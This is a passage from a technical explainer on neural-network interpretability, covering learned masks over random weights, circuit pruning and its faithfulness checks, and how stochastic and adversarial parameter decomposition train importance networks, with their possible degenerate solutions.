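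De Cao and colleagues also optimised a separate mask for each input, without an explainer network. On a question-answering model, these masks resembled those found by exact search, which kept the answer and discarded nearly everything else, including the question. The trained explainer kept the question and the competing candidate answers. It had to predict what could be discarded from the model's hidden states, using one set of parameters for all inputs, so it couldn't tailor a shortcut to each example. This amortization saved computation and, by restricting the search, made the explanation more faithful.

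### Choosing parts can itself be learning

Freezing the weights stops later layers from adapting to a mask, but the mask itself can still learn, as researchers showed by applying masks to networks with random weights.

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze small image classifiers at their random starting weights and trained only a mask that kept or removed each weight. On MNIST, a learned mask raised accuracy from about 10% (chance) to 95.3%. They then replaced each weight with a constant of the same sign and rescaled each layer to make up for the missing weights. This raised accuracy to 98.0%, compared with 97.7% for the same network with ordinary trained weights.

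Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. Their method gives every weight a score and uses only the weights with the highest scores in each layer. Training changes the scores and never the weights. For a weight $w_{uv}$ that connects neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, the score changes in proportion to

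$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w_{uv}$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss, $Z_u$ is the output of neuron $u$ and $I_v$ is the input to neuron $v$. Without the last factor, this would be the usual gradient step for the weight itself. Mask training therefore uses the same information about the task as ordinary training and stores the result in a different set of numbers.

| Task and network | Random weights, learned mask | Trained weights |
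|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected network | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), six convolutional layers | 76.5% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet, Wide ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 78.1% |

In the last row, the mask kept 20.6 million of about 69 million random weights. The result matched that of ResNet-34, a smaller network with 21.8 million trained weights.

Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by counting subnetworks. Let $q$ be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork of random weights works well, and let $S$ be the number of subnetworks. If the subnetworks are treated as independent, the probability that none of them works is $(1-q)^S$, which approaches zero as the network gets wider because $S$ grows so fast. Their masks also worked best on the smaller photographs when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range where the number of possible masks is largest. A mask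 that keeps 30% of 69 million weights can store up to about 61 million bits, which is plenty of room for a learned solution.

Masks can do this for language too. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built all the layers of a translation model by applying different masks to the same random weights. With a pretrained embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, the masked models scored 98% and 92% as high as trained models on two standard translation datasets.

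These masks are the same for every input, so they can't encode information about a particular image, as an L2X selector's mask can. They store a general solution to the task. An importance network, which outputs a new mask for each input, could in principle do both.

### Controls for a learned mask

Training a mask that makes a trained model perform a task may therefore have found a computation already in the model or constructed one from its parts. *Break It Down* (2023), which looks for subnetworks that handle separate parts of a task, controls for this by repeating the mask training on a model with random weights. If random weights gave the same results, the subnetworks would not be evidence of what the trained model had learned.

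The random model also provides a better baseline than nominal chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar control for a method that trains no masks and looks for meaningful features in single dimensions of a language model. Chance is 0.5, but untrained versions of three models scored 0.60 to 0.68 because similar words already have similar input vectors. The trained versions scored 0.76 to 0.84.

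Repeating the search with different random seeds tests whether the mask is unique. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023), three seeds produced three masks over GPT-2 small for the same facts. Of all the weights that appeared in at least one mask, only about 3.7% appeared in all three. Removing only these shared weights did not make the model worse at predicting the facts, while removing the combined weights of all three masks did more damage than removing those of one. Each search evidently found one of many possible sets of weights, so a single mask shouldn't be read as the place where the model stores the facts.

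A trained model contains many useful parts, and a mask might combine them into a computation that the model never performs. Testing the method on a random model can't rule this out, but one can check for it by training a mask on the real model for a task the model never learned.

### Circuits found by pruning

A *circuit* is a small set of a model's components, and the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues search for a circuit by optimising a mask over connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned these models down to small circuits for particular tasks, and many of the remaining parts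 corresponded to recognisable concepts.

A February 2026 post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reports an attempt to replicate this work on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Its author confirmed that the sparse models usually had smaller circuits, which looked interpretable, and then tried the kind of control just described. In the real task, the model had to continue "when rita went to the woods" with "she", or with "he" for a male name. In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate on the nonsense task, while the real task needed about 10 nodes.

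The difference in size is some evidence that the model's real computations are easier to find than invented ones. But a 30-node circuit is still small, and someone who saw only the circuit and its accuracy could easily conclude that the model had learned the rule.

Circuits for real tasks could also work differently from the full model. The full model used an attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in the text, to focus on the person's name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still worked because pruning had kept only nodes that responded strongly to names, so nothing else of importance reached the output. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.

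A pruned circuit can also behave differently from the full model on prompts unlike those used for pruning. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person named. Pruning used only prompts where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it couldn't have been relying on that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, but many of these circuits used only the shortcut and failed almost completely on same-gender prompts.

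One cause is a version of the rescaling problem. Before producing its output, the model normalises its activations to a standard size. A pruned circuit may push only weakly towards the right answer, but normalisation amplifies that push. When the author fixed the amplification at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the amplification improved results on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened them in another.

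The author had also set pruned activations to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits in the replication, but the author later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones. The failures are therefore clear for this version of the method, but it is less certain that the original shares them.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

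Researchers usually judge a circuit by its *faithfulness score*, which measures how closely the model's output matches the original when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether this score identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They compared circuits found by four search methods, including Edge-SP, which learns a mask over connections. Their main score was the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model. They then checked how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts or, in one task, a correct answer.

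In their standard test, connections outside the circuit carried activations from a different prompt. On four tasks in pretrained language models, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 13.2% of the pairs from Edge-SP and in 15.9% to 24.4% of the pairs from the other methods. Random guessing would be wrong in nearly half of the pairs, so the score does carry information about which circuit is better. For Edge-SP, a wrong choice lost only about two percentage points on average. When zeros replaced the outside activations, Edge-SP's error rate rose to 42.9% and the average loss to 11.8 points.

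Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replacement of signals outside the circuit. A circuit can score well because it works well with the replaced signals, even if it reproduces the model's normal behaviour less well than a lower-scoring circuit. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts, and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. The search had many chances to succeed, with up to 50 attempts per pair, but a correction counted only if it also worked on the second set of prompts.

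They also relied on replaced signals to judge which circuit was better, measuring agreement while activations from other prompts were substituted in. This test measures behaviour under one fixed intervention, so it can't directly show which circuit matches the model's internal computation.

These errors matter more when a search method trains on the score. *MechRL* (2026) trains a reinforcement learning agent to remove connections from GPT-2 small, with faithfulness as the reward. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent also found a circuit that scored highly on faithfulness for a behaviour it had never seen. This is good evidence that the agent learned a general way to obtain high scores, but a circuit adapted to the replaced signals would also score highly.

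Removing everything outside a circuit at once can also hide parts with large effects that cancel out. Suppose three parts of a model contribute 2, 5 and −5 to an output of 2. A mask can keep the first part and delete the other two without changing the output, even though both deleted parts had a large effect. In a comment on the February post, a developer of parameter decomposition described such cancellation as a way to get almost any result from very few nodes. The developer had seen similar effects when pruning graphs built from decompositions. For these graphs, Bushnaq and colleagues refit the importance scores to a specific behaviour.

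The comment recommends the partial ablations, random or adversarial, that recent decomposition methods use in training. In the example, deleting only the −5 changes the output from 2 to 7, which shows that the −5 mattered. Without limits, the adversary could break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on individual inputs, so the developer's team made it choose one pattern of deletions for a whole batch of inputs.

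## How parameter decomposition trains its importance network

Parameter decomposition learns its subcomponents together with the importance network that scores them, whereas pruning methods choose among parts a model already has, such as individual weights or connections. The two recent versions of parameter decomposition are stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, 2025) and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, 2026).

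Both methods assume that any one input needs only a small part of what the model has learned. Goodfire's *VPD Explainer*, an introduction from the company behind VPD, gives the example of weights that encode the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If a prompt doesn't require this fact, removing those weights should leave the output unchanged.

### Splitting a matrix into subcomponents

Each subcomponent is the product of an output vector $U_c$ and an input vector $V_c$. A weight matrix $W$ is approximately the sum of $C$ of them:

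$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}U_cV_c^{\top}$$

Given activations $a$, a subcomponent computes the number $V_c^{\top}a$, its *inner activation*, and outputs $U_c$ multiplied by that number. This form also saves memory. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, while each of its subcomponents needs only 3,840 numbers to store. In the earlier attribution-based method, every component was as large as the whole target model.

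A matrix's rank is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that can add up to it. SPD and VPD allow more subcomponents than that because a model can store more features than it has dimensions (*superposition*), as long as few are active at once. A standard toy model compresses five input features into two numbers, using a matrix with two rows and five columns. The matrix has rank 2, so two subcomponents could reproduce it, but nearly every input would then need both. Five subcomponents, each filling a different column, also add up exactly to the matrix, and an input with a single active feature then needs only one of them.

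Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) applied VPD to a four-layer language model. They gave each of its 768 by 3,072 matrices 3,072 or 3,584 subcomponents, although a matrix of that size has rank 768 at most. After training, about 10,000 of the model's 38,912 subcomponents were still in use, and each position in a text needed 205 on average.

### One training step

A training step of SPD goes as follows:

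1. Run the target model on a batch of inputs. Record its outputs and the activations that enter each weight matrix.
2. Compute every subcomponent's inner activation. From this, the importance network predicts an importance $g$ between 0 and 1.
3. Draw a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input, and set its mask to $m=g+(1-g)\,r$.
4. Multiply the subcomponents by their masks, add them up into new weight matrices, and run the model with those.
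5. Measure how far the result is from the target model's output.
6. Add the other losses, and adjust the subcomponents and the importance network together to reduce the total.

The importance is a lower limit on the mask. The mask is always 1 when $g=1$ and can be anything from 0 to 1 when $g=0$. If $g=0.2$ and $r=0.5$, it is 0.6. A low importance is therefore a prediction that the subcomponent can be turned down to any level above that limit, and random draws of $r$ test this. VPD also uses values of $r$ optimized to do damage.

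The mask's derivative with respect to $g$ is $1-r$, so the gradient of the error can pass back through the mask to the importance network. The gradient also reaches the subcomponents, even those with an importance of zero, because their masks are almost never exactly zero. The attribution-based method ran only the highest-scoring components on each input, so a component that it wrongly left out got no training signal from that input.

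A simple case shows how the importance settles. Suppose a subcomponent adds an amount $c$ to the model's only output. A mask of $m$ then causes an error of $(1-m)c$. If $m$ is drawn evenly between $g$ and 1, and the penalty is $\lambda g$, the average loss is

$$\frac{c^2(1-g)^2}{3}+\lambda g,\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad g=1-\frac{3\lambda}{2c^2}$$

or at $g=0$ if that expression is negative. With $\lambda=0.003$, the penalty weight that Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) used for their smallest toy models, a subcomponent with $c=1$ gets an importance of about 0.996. One that contributes less than about 0.067 gets zero. If $\lambda$ rises to 0.4, the importance falls to 0.4 even for $c=1$. An importance of zero therefore means that the subcomponent's effect was too small to justify the penalty, which is weaker than having no effect at all.

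### What each loss prevents

| Loss | Used in | What it penalises | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-mask reconstruction | SPD, VPD | Changes in the output under random masks | In SPD, scoring everything 0 becomes optimal; in VPD, training can stall early |
| Layerwise reconstruction | SPD | The same, with one matrix masked at a time | Random masks on all the other matrices make the training signal noisy |
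| Importance minimality | SPD, VPD | High importances | Scoring everything 1 is optimal |
| Weight sum | SPD, VPD | Any gap between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights | The subcomponents can describe a different network with the same outputs |
| Frequency minimality | VPD | Subcomponents that many inputs need | One subcomponent can combine unrelated computations |
| Adversarial reconstruction | VPD | Changes in the output under deliberately harmful masks | Rare but damaging combinations go unnoticed |

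The entry for SPD's random-mask loss assumes that its layerwise version is missing too, since either one penalises a changed output.

Without the minimality loss, the importance network could score everything 1, and any split that adds up to the original weights would be equally good. The loss sums $g^p$ over all subcomponents, where $g$ is a subcomponent's importance and $p$ sets how strongly small values count. An importance of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the loss if $p=2$ but about 0.16 if $p=0.4$. The lower exponent pushes leftover importances to zero more effectively, but it makes training harder. VPD therefore starts with $p=2$ and gradually lowers it to 0.4.

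An exponent above 1 would be a poor choice for many sparse methods, because they could reduce the penalty by splitting one strongly active feature into several weakly active ones. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) explain that in parameter decomposition, splitting a needed subcomponent in two doubles the penalty, because the model needs both halves and so both get an importance near 1.

The layerwise loss runs the model separately for each matrix, which would take 24 runs per step for VPD's language model. VPD instead masks a randomly chosen set of matrices in a single run. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) had introduced a similar loss for decompositions that use only a few examples, so that the masked model could not rely on any subcomponent being important every time.

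**Frequency minimality** addresses a different problem, which is that even a rank-one matrix can serve two purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) saw signs of subcomponents that took part in one computation when the inner activation was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative. The ordinary penalty doesn't favor splitting such a subcomponent in two. If the two computations are needed at 500 positions each, with an importance of 1 at each position, the total importance is 1,000 whether one subcomponent handles both or two handle one each.

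VPD adds a term that grows slightly faster than the total. If $s_c$ is the sum of $g^p$ for subcomponent $c$ over all positions in a batch, the term is proportional to

$$\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$$

The combined subcomponent contributes about 9,970 to this sum, while the two separate ones together contribute about 8,970, so splitting now gives the smaller sum. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) motivate the logarithm with an argument about precision, since errors in a frequently used subcomponent do more total damage. But they chose the formula largely by experiment and are not confident that it is the best one.

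### Do the pieces have to add up to the weights?

Different weights can produce the same outputs, as when a smaller gate is offset by a larger weight after it. Without the weight-sum loss, the subcomponents could therefore describe a rescaled version of the target model, or a network that works quite differently. The loss prevents this by training the subcomponents to sum to the target model's own weights when every mask is 1.

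The constraint also limits how finely a decomposition can divide a simple operation. Transcoders, a popular alternative, imitate a layer with a new and usually much wider set of features. If the layer only applies one linear map, a wider transcoder can split it into ever narrower features, each active on fewer inputs. Adding subcomponents in this way would make their sum exceed the original weights. A filler subcomponent that no input activates could cancel the excess, as in the eight-direction example, so the constraint works only if training also restores the supposedly inactive subcomponents.

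In VPD, the sum is exact by definition. Whatever the subcomponents leave out becomes an additional piece,

$$\Delta=W-\sum_cU_cV_c^{\top}$$

with its importance fixed at zero. This piece can have any rank, so it could hide a lot of computation. VPD therefore masks it at varying strengths like any other unimportant piece and also penalises its size. At the end of training, the mean squared gap was 0.0000024, so a typical weight was off by about 0.0015. Because the penalty's coefficient is ten million, this small gap accounted for about 24 of the total loss of 24.6. The total is thus almost useless for judging how well the masked model reproduces the output.

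A serious objection to parameter decomposition is that a model's real mechanisms may not add up to its weights. Suppose a layer copies a vector of two numbers, and the vector can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. The natural way to split the layer is into three pieces, each of which copies the part of the vector along one feature's direction. But these pieces add up to one and a half times the layer's weights. Scaling each piece to two-thirds corrects the sum, but then each piece alone passes on its feature at only two-thirds strength.

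A commenter on the SPD paper's announcement raised a general version of this objection, arguing that if the same weights take part in several computations at once, the weights needed for each computation should add up to more than the model contains. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that in their theoretical constructions, circuits in superposition interfere with each other, but each still has its own set of weights, and these sets add up to the whole model. They also argued that a model can have more features than dimensions but can't have more circuits than weights. On this view, the copying layer treats all three features alike, so splitting it into three mechanisms would be a mistake.

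This answer works well for the copying layer, but it doesn't settle what happens in trained networks, since the constructions show only that a network can compute many things with weights that add up. Nonlinear neurons are another complication. If a neuron outputs $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ and both inputs are 0.8, its output is 0.6, but either input alone gives zero. The weights for $a$ and $b$ still add up, but neither has any effect by itself on this input. A weaker requirement would be that any chosen group of mechanisms can be run by some set of weights, without these sets having to add up.

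### Toy models with known answers

Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tested SPD on small models whose mechanisms they largely knew in advance. In the superposition models, each correct subcomponent should match one column of the first matrix. They measured the match in direction by cosine similarity (1 means identical) and divided the subcomponent's length by the column's:

| Toy model | Match in direction | Ratio of lengths |
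|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, with a copying layer | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions, with a copying layer | 1.000 | 1.031 |

In the smallest model, SPD could use 20 subcomponents, but 15 shrank to almost zero and the other five matched the five columns. The earlier attribution-based method found pieces that were about 10% too short in the two models without a copying layer.

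The copying layers tested the eight-direction trick directly. SPD found two subcomponents for the two-dimensional layer and ten for the ten-dimensional one, the fewest that can add up to the original layer. If it had used the trick to exploit its importance network, it would have divided the layer into many narrow directions. The individual directions are arbitrary, but the subcomponents are active together on nearly every input, so grouping them recovers the layer. These results are good evidence that the losses can work as intended, but each importance network in these tests was tiny and received only one number.

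Another toy model has 50 neurons and learns to output $x+\max(0,x)$ for each of 100 inputs. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per input, and each used the neurons almost exactly as the target model did. It split the matrix leading out of them into 50 subcomponents that mostly acted together, as a single mechanism. The attribution-based method had split this second matrix into about 100 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give reasons for preferring SPD's result, but they had not known which answer to expect, so it doesn't count as recovering a known mechanism.

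The commenter found this disappointing because the unsplit matrix was the interesting one. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that models computing in superposition should usually apply such a matrix as one overall transformation, and that SPD ought to show this. They conceded that the model was a worse test than they had hoped, because later work suggested it was not really computing in superposition.

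SPD also worked on versions with the neurons spread over two or three layers, although the results depended on the random seed. In the two-layer version, the subcomponents' effects were slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) could not explain why.

The results also depended on the penalty weight. Several subcomponents were important for the same input when it was too low, while too high a weight split the outgoing matrix into too many pieces and pushed importances well below 1. This second failure arose partly because SPD let importances fall slightly below zero to avoid dead gradients, which made some masks negative. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) found that the spurious splitting largely disappeared once they prevented this, and they called negative importances a bad idea in their announcement of VPD.

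In a toy model, a wrong penalty is easy to spot because the pieces don't match the known answer. Few such checks exist for a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) suggest testing whether SPD finds mechanisms that are already known, such as the separate entry for each word in the embedding matrix, or a copying layer inserted for the test.

### From 49 parameters to 540 million

SPD gives every subcomponent its own importance network. In most of the toy models, this network has 16 hidden units and 49 parameters. Its only input is the subcomponent's inner activation, so it can do little more than learn which range of values makes the subcomponent important.

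An importance network that receives only one number, the inner activation, has too little information for text. Christensen and Smith give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". In an early layer, the two occurrences of "bank" can produce the same inner activation, so the network has to give them the same importance. But the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows "manager". They therefore added a small attention layer, which lets each position's importance depend on other positions in the text.

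Stochastic Parameter Decomposition tests its method, SPD, on a two-layer model that must find an earlier marker in a sequence and repeat the token after it. In the known two-step solution, the token after the marker first receives information that it follows the marker, and the last position then attends to that token and copies it. SPD used one subcomponent in each of five of the six matrices and 11 in the other, which has to carry the identity of one of 128 possible tokens. The subcomponents were active mostly at the expected positions.

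VPD replaced the separate networks with one transformer that scores all 38,912 subcomponents together. For each position in a text, it works in four stages:

1. It takes the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices, brings each set to a standard scale, and joins them into a vector of 27,648 numbers.
2. A linear layer reduces this vector to 2,048 numbers.
3. Eight transformer layers process the result, with attention to both earlier and later positions.
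4. Another linear layer outputs one number per subcomponent, which is then limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The published dimensions are enough to work out its size:

| Part of the importance network | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 27,648 × 2,048 | 56.6 million |
| Attention | 8 × 4 × 2,048² | 134.2 million |
| Feedforward networks | 8 × 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 268.4 million |
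| Output layer | 2,048 × 38,912 | 79.7 million |
| **Total, without small bias terms** | | **539.0 million** |

The importance network is 19 times as large as the part of the model it helps to explain, which is the 24 matrices that VPD decomposes, with about 28 million parameters in total. The subcomponents add 121 million trainable parameters. If VPD had kept SPD's 49-parameter networks, it would have needed 38,912 of them, with only 1.9 million parameters in total.

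The importance network's eight transformer layers alone have 14 times as many parameters as the decomposed matrices. This excludes the output layer, which has to be large because there are so many importances to predict. Parameter counts are a crude measure of what a network can compute. However, the transformer layers' input includes activations from the target model's last layer, so the network could compute much of the model's answer before setting the masks.

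Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) want an expressive importance network partly because whether a subcomponent matters can depend on later layers, which may cancel or ignore its output. A network with access only to the subcomponent's own layer would have to keep it active in case later layers use it. Attention to later positions also helps, because the target model processes text from left to right and information stored at one position matters only if it is used at a later one.

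They also argue that an importance, unlike a feature's activation in a sparse dictionary, is a prediction of whether turning down the subcomponent preserves the output. In theory, any method of making that prediction is acceptable, and a more accurate one is better. But if only a very complex function can detect a dictionary feature, one may doubt that the model represents it at all.

This argument is convincing if the subcomponents are fixed. But in SPD and VPD they are still changing, so a more expressive importance network can also change which set of subcomponents is optimal.

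There is little evidence so far on how large the importance network needs to be. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) recommend giving it between half and twice as many layers as the target model, and making it wider than the target to fit activations from every layer. They say they explored depth less than some other settings, and expect larger target models to need larger importance networks.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) instead use an encoder that reads the activations at one position only and switches each subcomponent fully on or off. The encoder must also reconstruct those activations from its scores, which ties each subcomponent to a feature of the activations. Cao and colleagues train the subcomponents to reproduce their own matrix's output rather than the model's final output. They leave out the weight-sum and ablation losses, after finding that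 these had mixed or negative effects.

This made it practical to decompose single matrices in much larger models, up to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B. On a matrix from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, a language model judged how coherent the subcomponents were by trying to pick out the one text example among five that didn't belong. It was right 62% of the time for the new method and 20% for VPD, which is no better than guessing. The test measures whether the inputs that activate a subcomponent have something in common, but it can't show that the subcomponents divide the matrix as the model uses it. Cao and colleagues note that transcoders are a special case of their formulation, so without the two losses, their method allows the kind of replacement that the weight-sum constraint was meant to exclude.

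## Degenerate solutions in parameter decomposition

VPD's importance network is large enough to compute much of the target model's answer, but it can affect the output only by setting masks. The danger therefore depends on how much computation masks can do and whether training rewards masks that do this computation.

### A different matrix at every position

In the target model, a weight matrix $W$ turns the activations $a_t$ at position $t$ into $Wa_t$, and $W$ is the same at every position of every text. The decomposed model computes

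$$\Big(\sum_c m_{t,c}\,U_cV_c^{\top}\Big)\,a_t$$

instead, where $m_{t,c}$ is the mask on subcomponent $c$ at position $t$. The importance network reads the whole text and sets a lower limit for each of these masks, so it largely determines which matrix the model applies at each position. In a text of 512 tokens, the target model's maximum, VPD's 24 matrices become 12,288.

A matrix that changes with the input can compute functions that a fixed one can't. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 1, so it copies a number $x$. A decomposition could use three subcomponents with weights 1, −2 and 2, which add up to 1. If the importance network always keeps the 1, keeps the −2 only when $x$ is negative, and never keeps the 2, the layer outputs the absolute value of $x$ instead of copying it. Even SPD's tiny importance networks could do this, because each only has to detect the sign of $x$.

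The worry about routing is that joint training will settle on a solution in which the importance network does part of the target model's calculation, and the explanation leaves that part out. This can happen because only the model's final output has to match. If a later layer of the target model takes the absolute value, the decomposition can skip that step, while the subcomponents still add up to the right weights and few of them are important on any input. *Making sense of parameter-space decomposition* calls this cheating, since importance networks are supposed to decide only which parts the model can do without.

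L2X's selector could pass the answer through its choices only if the predictor had learned to decode them. A parameter decomposition can do this without a learned decoder, because each subcomponent adds its own output vector directly to the model's activations. For example, a subcomponent in the last layer whose input vector responds to something found in nearly every text could push the output towards "Paris" whenever it is on. If the importance network infers that the answer is Paris and keeps this subcomponent, the masked model gives the right answer without having retrieved the fact.

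### Room for a code

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) counted 9,972 live subcomponents in their language model's decomposition, of which 205 were important at an average position. By the capacity formula for selectors, the choice can carry up to

$$\log_2\binom{9972}{205}\approx 1{,}436\ \text{bits}$$

at each position. Naming one of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary takes only about 16. Matching the target model requires a probability for every token, not just one name, but 1,400 bits go a long way there too. They could name the 50 likeliest tokens and give each a probability to 12 bits of precision.

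The published counts for each layer lead to nearly the same total:

| Layer | Live subcomponents | Important at an average position | Bits available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,709 | 44.6 | about 340 |
| 2 | 848 | 18.9 | about 130 |
| 3 | 1,943 | 49.5 | about 330 |
| 4 | 3,472 | 92.0 | about 610 |

These figures are upper bounds on how much information an on-or-off choice of that size could convey, and they are not evidence that VPD conveys any information this way. A perfectly faithful decomposition with the same counts would have the same capacity, because its scores would also vary from one input to the next.

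The real variation must also be smaller than the formula allows, because the formula treats every set of 205 subcomponents as equally likely, while some subcomponents are important almost everywhere. For instance, two that help the model attend to recent tokens are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, so learning whether they are on provides only about 0.2 and 0.02 bits, respectively. Fractional scores would add some capacity, though Bushnaq and colleagues describe the scores as largely binary. Still, the estimate rules out the reassuring argument that masks can't carry enough information to encode the answer.

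### Seeing the rest of the text

The target model predicts each token from the ones before it. VPD's importance network also receives activations from later positions, including those of the token that the target model is predicting. In principle, the network could produce masks that make the decomposed model predict the actual next token.

Training does little to encourage the importance network to look ahead to the next word, because VPD's loss is the KL divergence from the target model's own output. Suppose the target model assigns 60% to "Paris" and 40% to "Lyon", while an importance network that looks ahead makes the masked model assign 99% to whichever word comes next. The divergence is then about 1.2 when the next word is "Paris" and 2.1 when it is "Lyon", whereas reproducing the 60–40 split gives a divergence of zero. If the loss instead measured predictions against the real text,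 looking ahead would cut it from 0.67 to 0.01 on average.

This loss removes the reward for predicting the future but still rewards encoding the target model's own prediction. The importance network can do this without looking ahead, because it already receives activations from the target model's last layer.

Later tokens can also make correct scores misleading. When a text mentions Marie Curie, the target model may retrieve her birthplace, her profession and her prizes, because the text that follows could require any of them. If the text continues "was born in", the importance network can use those later words to score only the birthplace as important. The scores are correct by their definition, since removing the other facts wouldn't change the output. But they don't show everything the model retrieved at her name, and a different continuation would change them. This is the hindsight bias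 that De Cao and colleagues described, caused here by access to later text.

### A made-up component for every input

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) construct an extreme case to show how degenerate a decomposition could be. For each input $x$ in the training data, they define a component $\theta_x$ whose weights make the network give exactly the target model's output on $x$. Its importance is 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other input. A final component, with an importance of 0 on every input, equals the target model's weights minus the sum of the other components.

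The result is a large lookup table. It reproduces every training output exactly and needs one component per input, and its components add up to the target model's weights. But building it requires no knowledge of how the target model works inside, and it would be useless on new inputs.

The frequency penalty would make this problem worse by favoring a table with one invented component per input over a single general component. In a batch of 1,000 inputs, each invented component is important once, so together they add 1,000 to the penalty. A general component that all 1,000 inputs need would add about 9,970. The ordinary importance penalty is 1,000 in both cases. The table is excluded because unimportant components must be restorable in any combination, and restoring the components for other inputs would ruin the output.

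VPD had too few subcomponents to build the full table. It had 38,912 of them and trained on about 13 billion positions (400,000 batches of 64 texts with 512 tokens each), or roughly 340,000 positions per subcomponent. A coarser table, with one subcomponent for each family of similar inputs, would fit easily, and the eight-direction trick is a small example of one.

### Components that cancel

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) also consider two components that can be removed together but not separately, like the contributions of 5 and −5 in the pruning example. They count both as important, because the output must be preserved when any combination of unimportant components is removed.

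The weights −2 and 2 in the absolute-value example are such a pair. When $x$ is positive, the layer correctly outputs $x$ if both weights are on or both are off. It outputs $3x$ if only the 2 is on, and $-x$ if only the −2 is on.

The weight-sum loss alone does not rule out such cancelling pairs. A decomposition can include any rank-one matrix $P$ as long as it also includes $-P$, because the two sum to zero. The importance network can then switch on $P$ alone wherever that lowers the training loss. In the lookup table, the leftover component cancels all the invented components at once.

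*Making sense of parameter-space decomposition* considers redundancy, where a model has several modules doing roughly the same task in parallel. If either of two modules is enough for the right output, the importance network can keep one and score the other 0, or do the reverse, and both versions pass every ablation test. Its choice would not reflect anything about the target model, which runs both modules.

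### Training on the plain mask

The lookup table and the cancelling pair both depend on a loss that checks only the plain mask, which fully removes every unimportant component. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) measure reconstruction under that mask but leave it out of VPD's training. One version of their mask uses the importances themselves, and the other rounds every importance above zero up to 1.

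Their warning about training for near-perfect reconstruction under the plain mask applies to both versions. They report that such training is trivial in practice, and call it "cheating" because it need not capture more of the target model's computation.

Of the reported results, this one comes closest to an observation of the degenerate solutions that the constructions predict, but it doesn't establish that an importance network computed the answer. Subcomponents could also fit the plain mask more benignly, by absorbing small contributions from the subcomponents that the mask removes.

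Christensen and Smith train on the plain mask alongside random ones because it gives a less noisy signal and helps training converge. In their two-layer toy model, the reconstruction error under the plain mask fell to 0.0001. Because they trained to reduce this error, its low value is weak evidence that the subcomponents work as the target model does. The positions where the subcomponents were active are better evidence.

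Their measurements also suggest that a matching output only loosely constrains the steps before it. The KL divergence of the attention pattern was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. The larger figure may be harmless, because only one position in the first layer has to attend correctly for the model to succeed. Christensen and Smith also warn that an attention head isn't switched off when all the subcomponents that direct it have zero importance. With none of them active, the head still runs and spreads its attention evenly.

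### Faults in training

Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition uses only a few examples, most of the target model's weights play no part, and training can write new computation into the unused components if that produces a smaller circuit. They therefore mask only some of the layers at a time. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, instead account for the rest of the model by adding one high-rank component that handles all the data outside the chosen examples.

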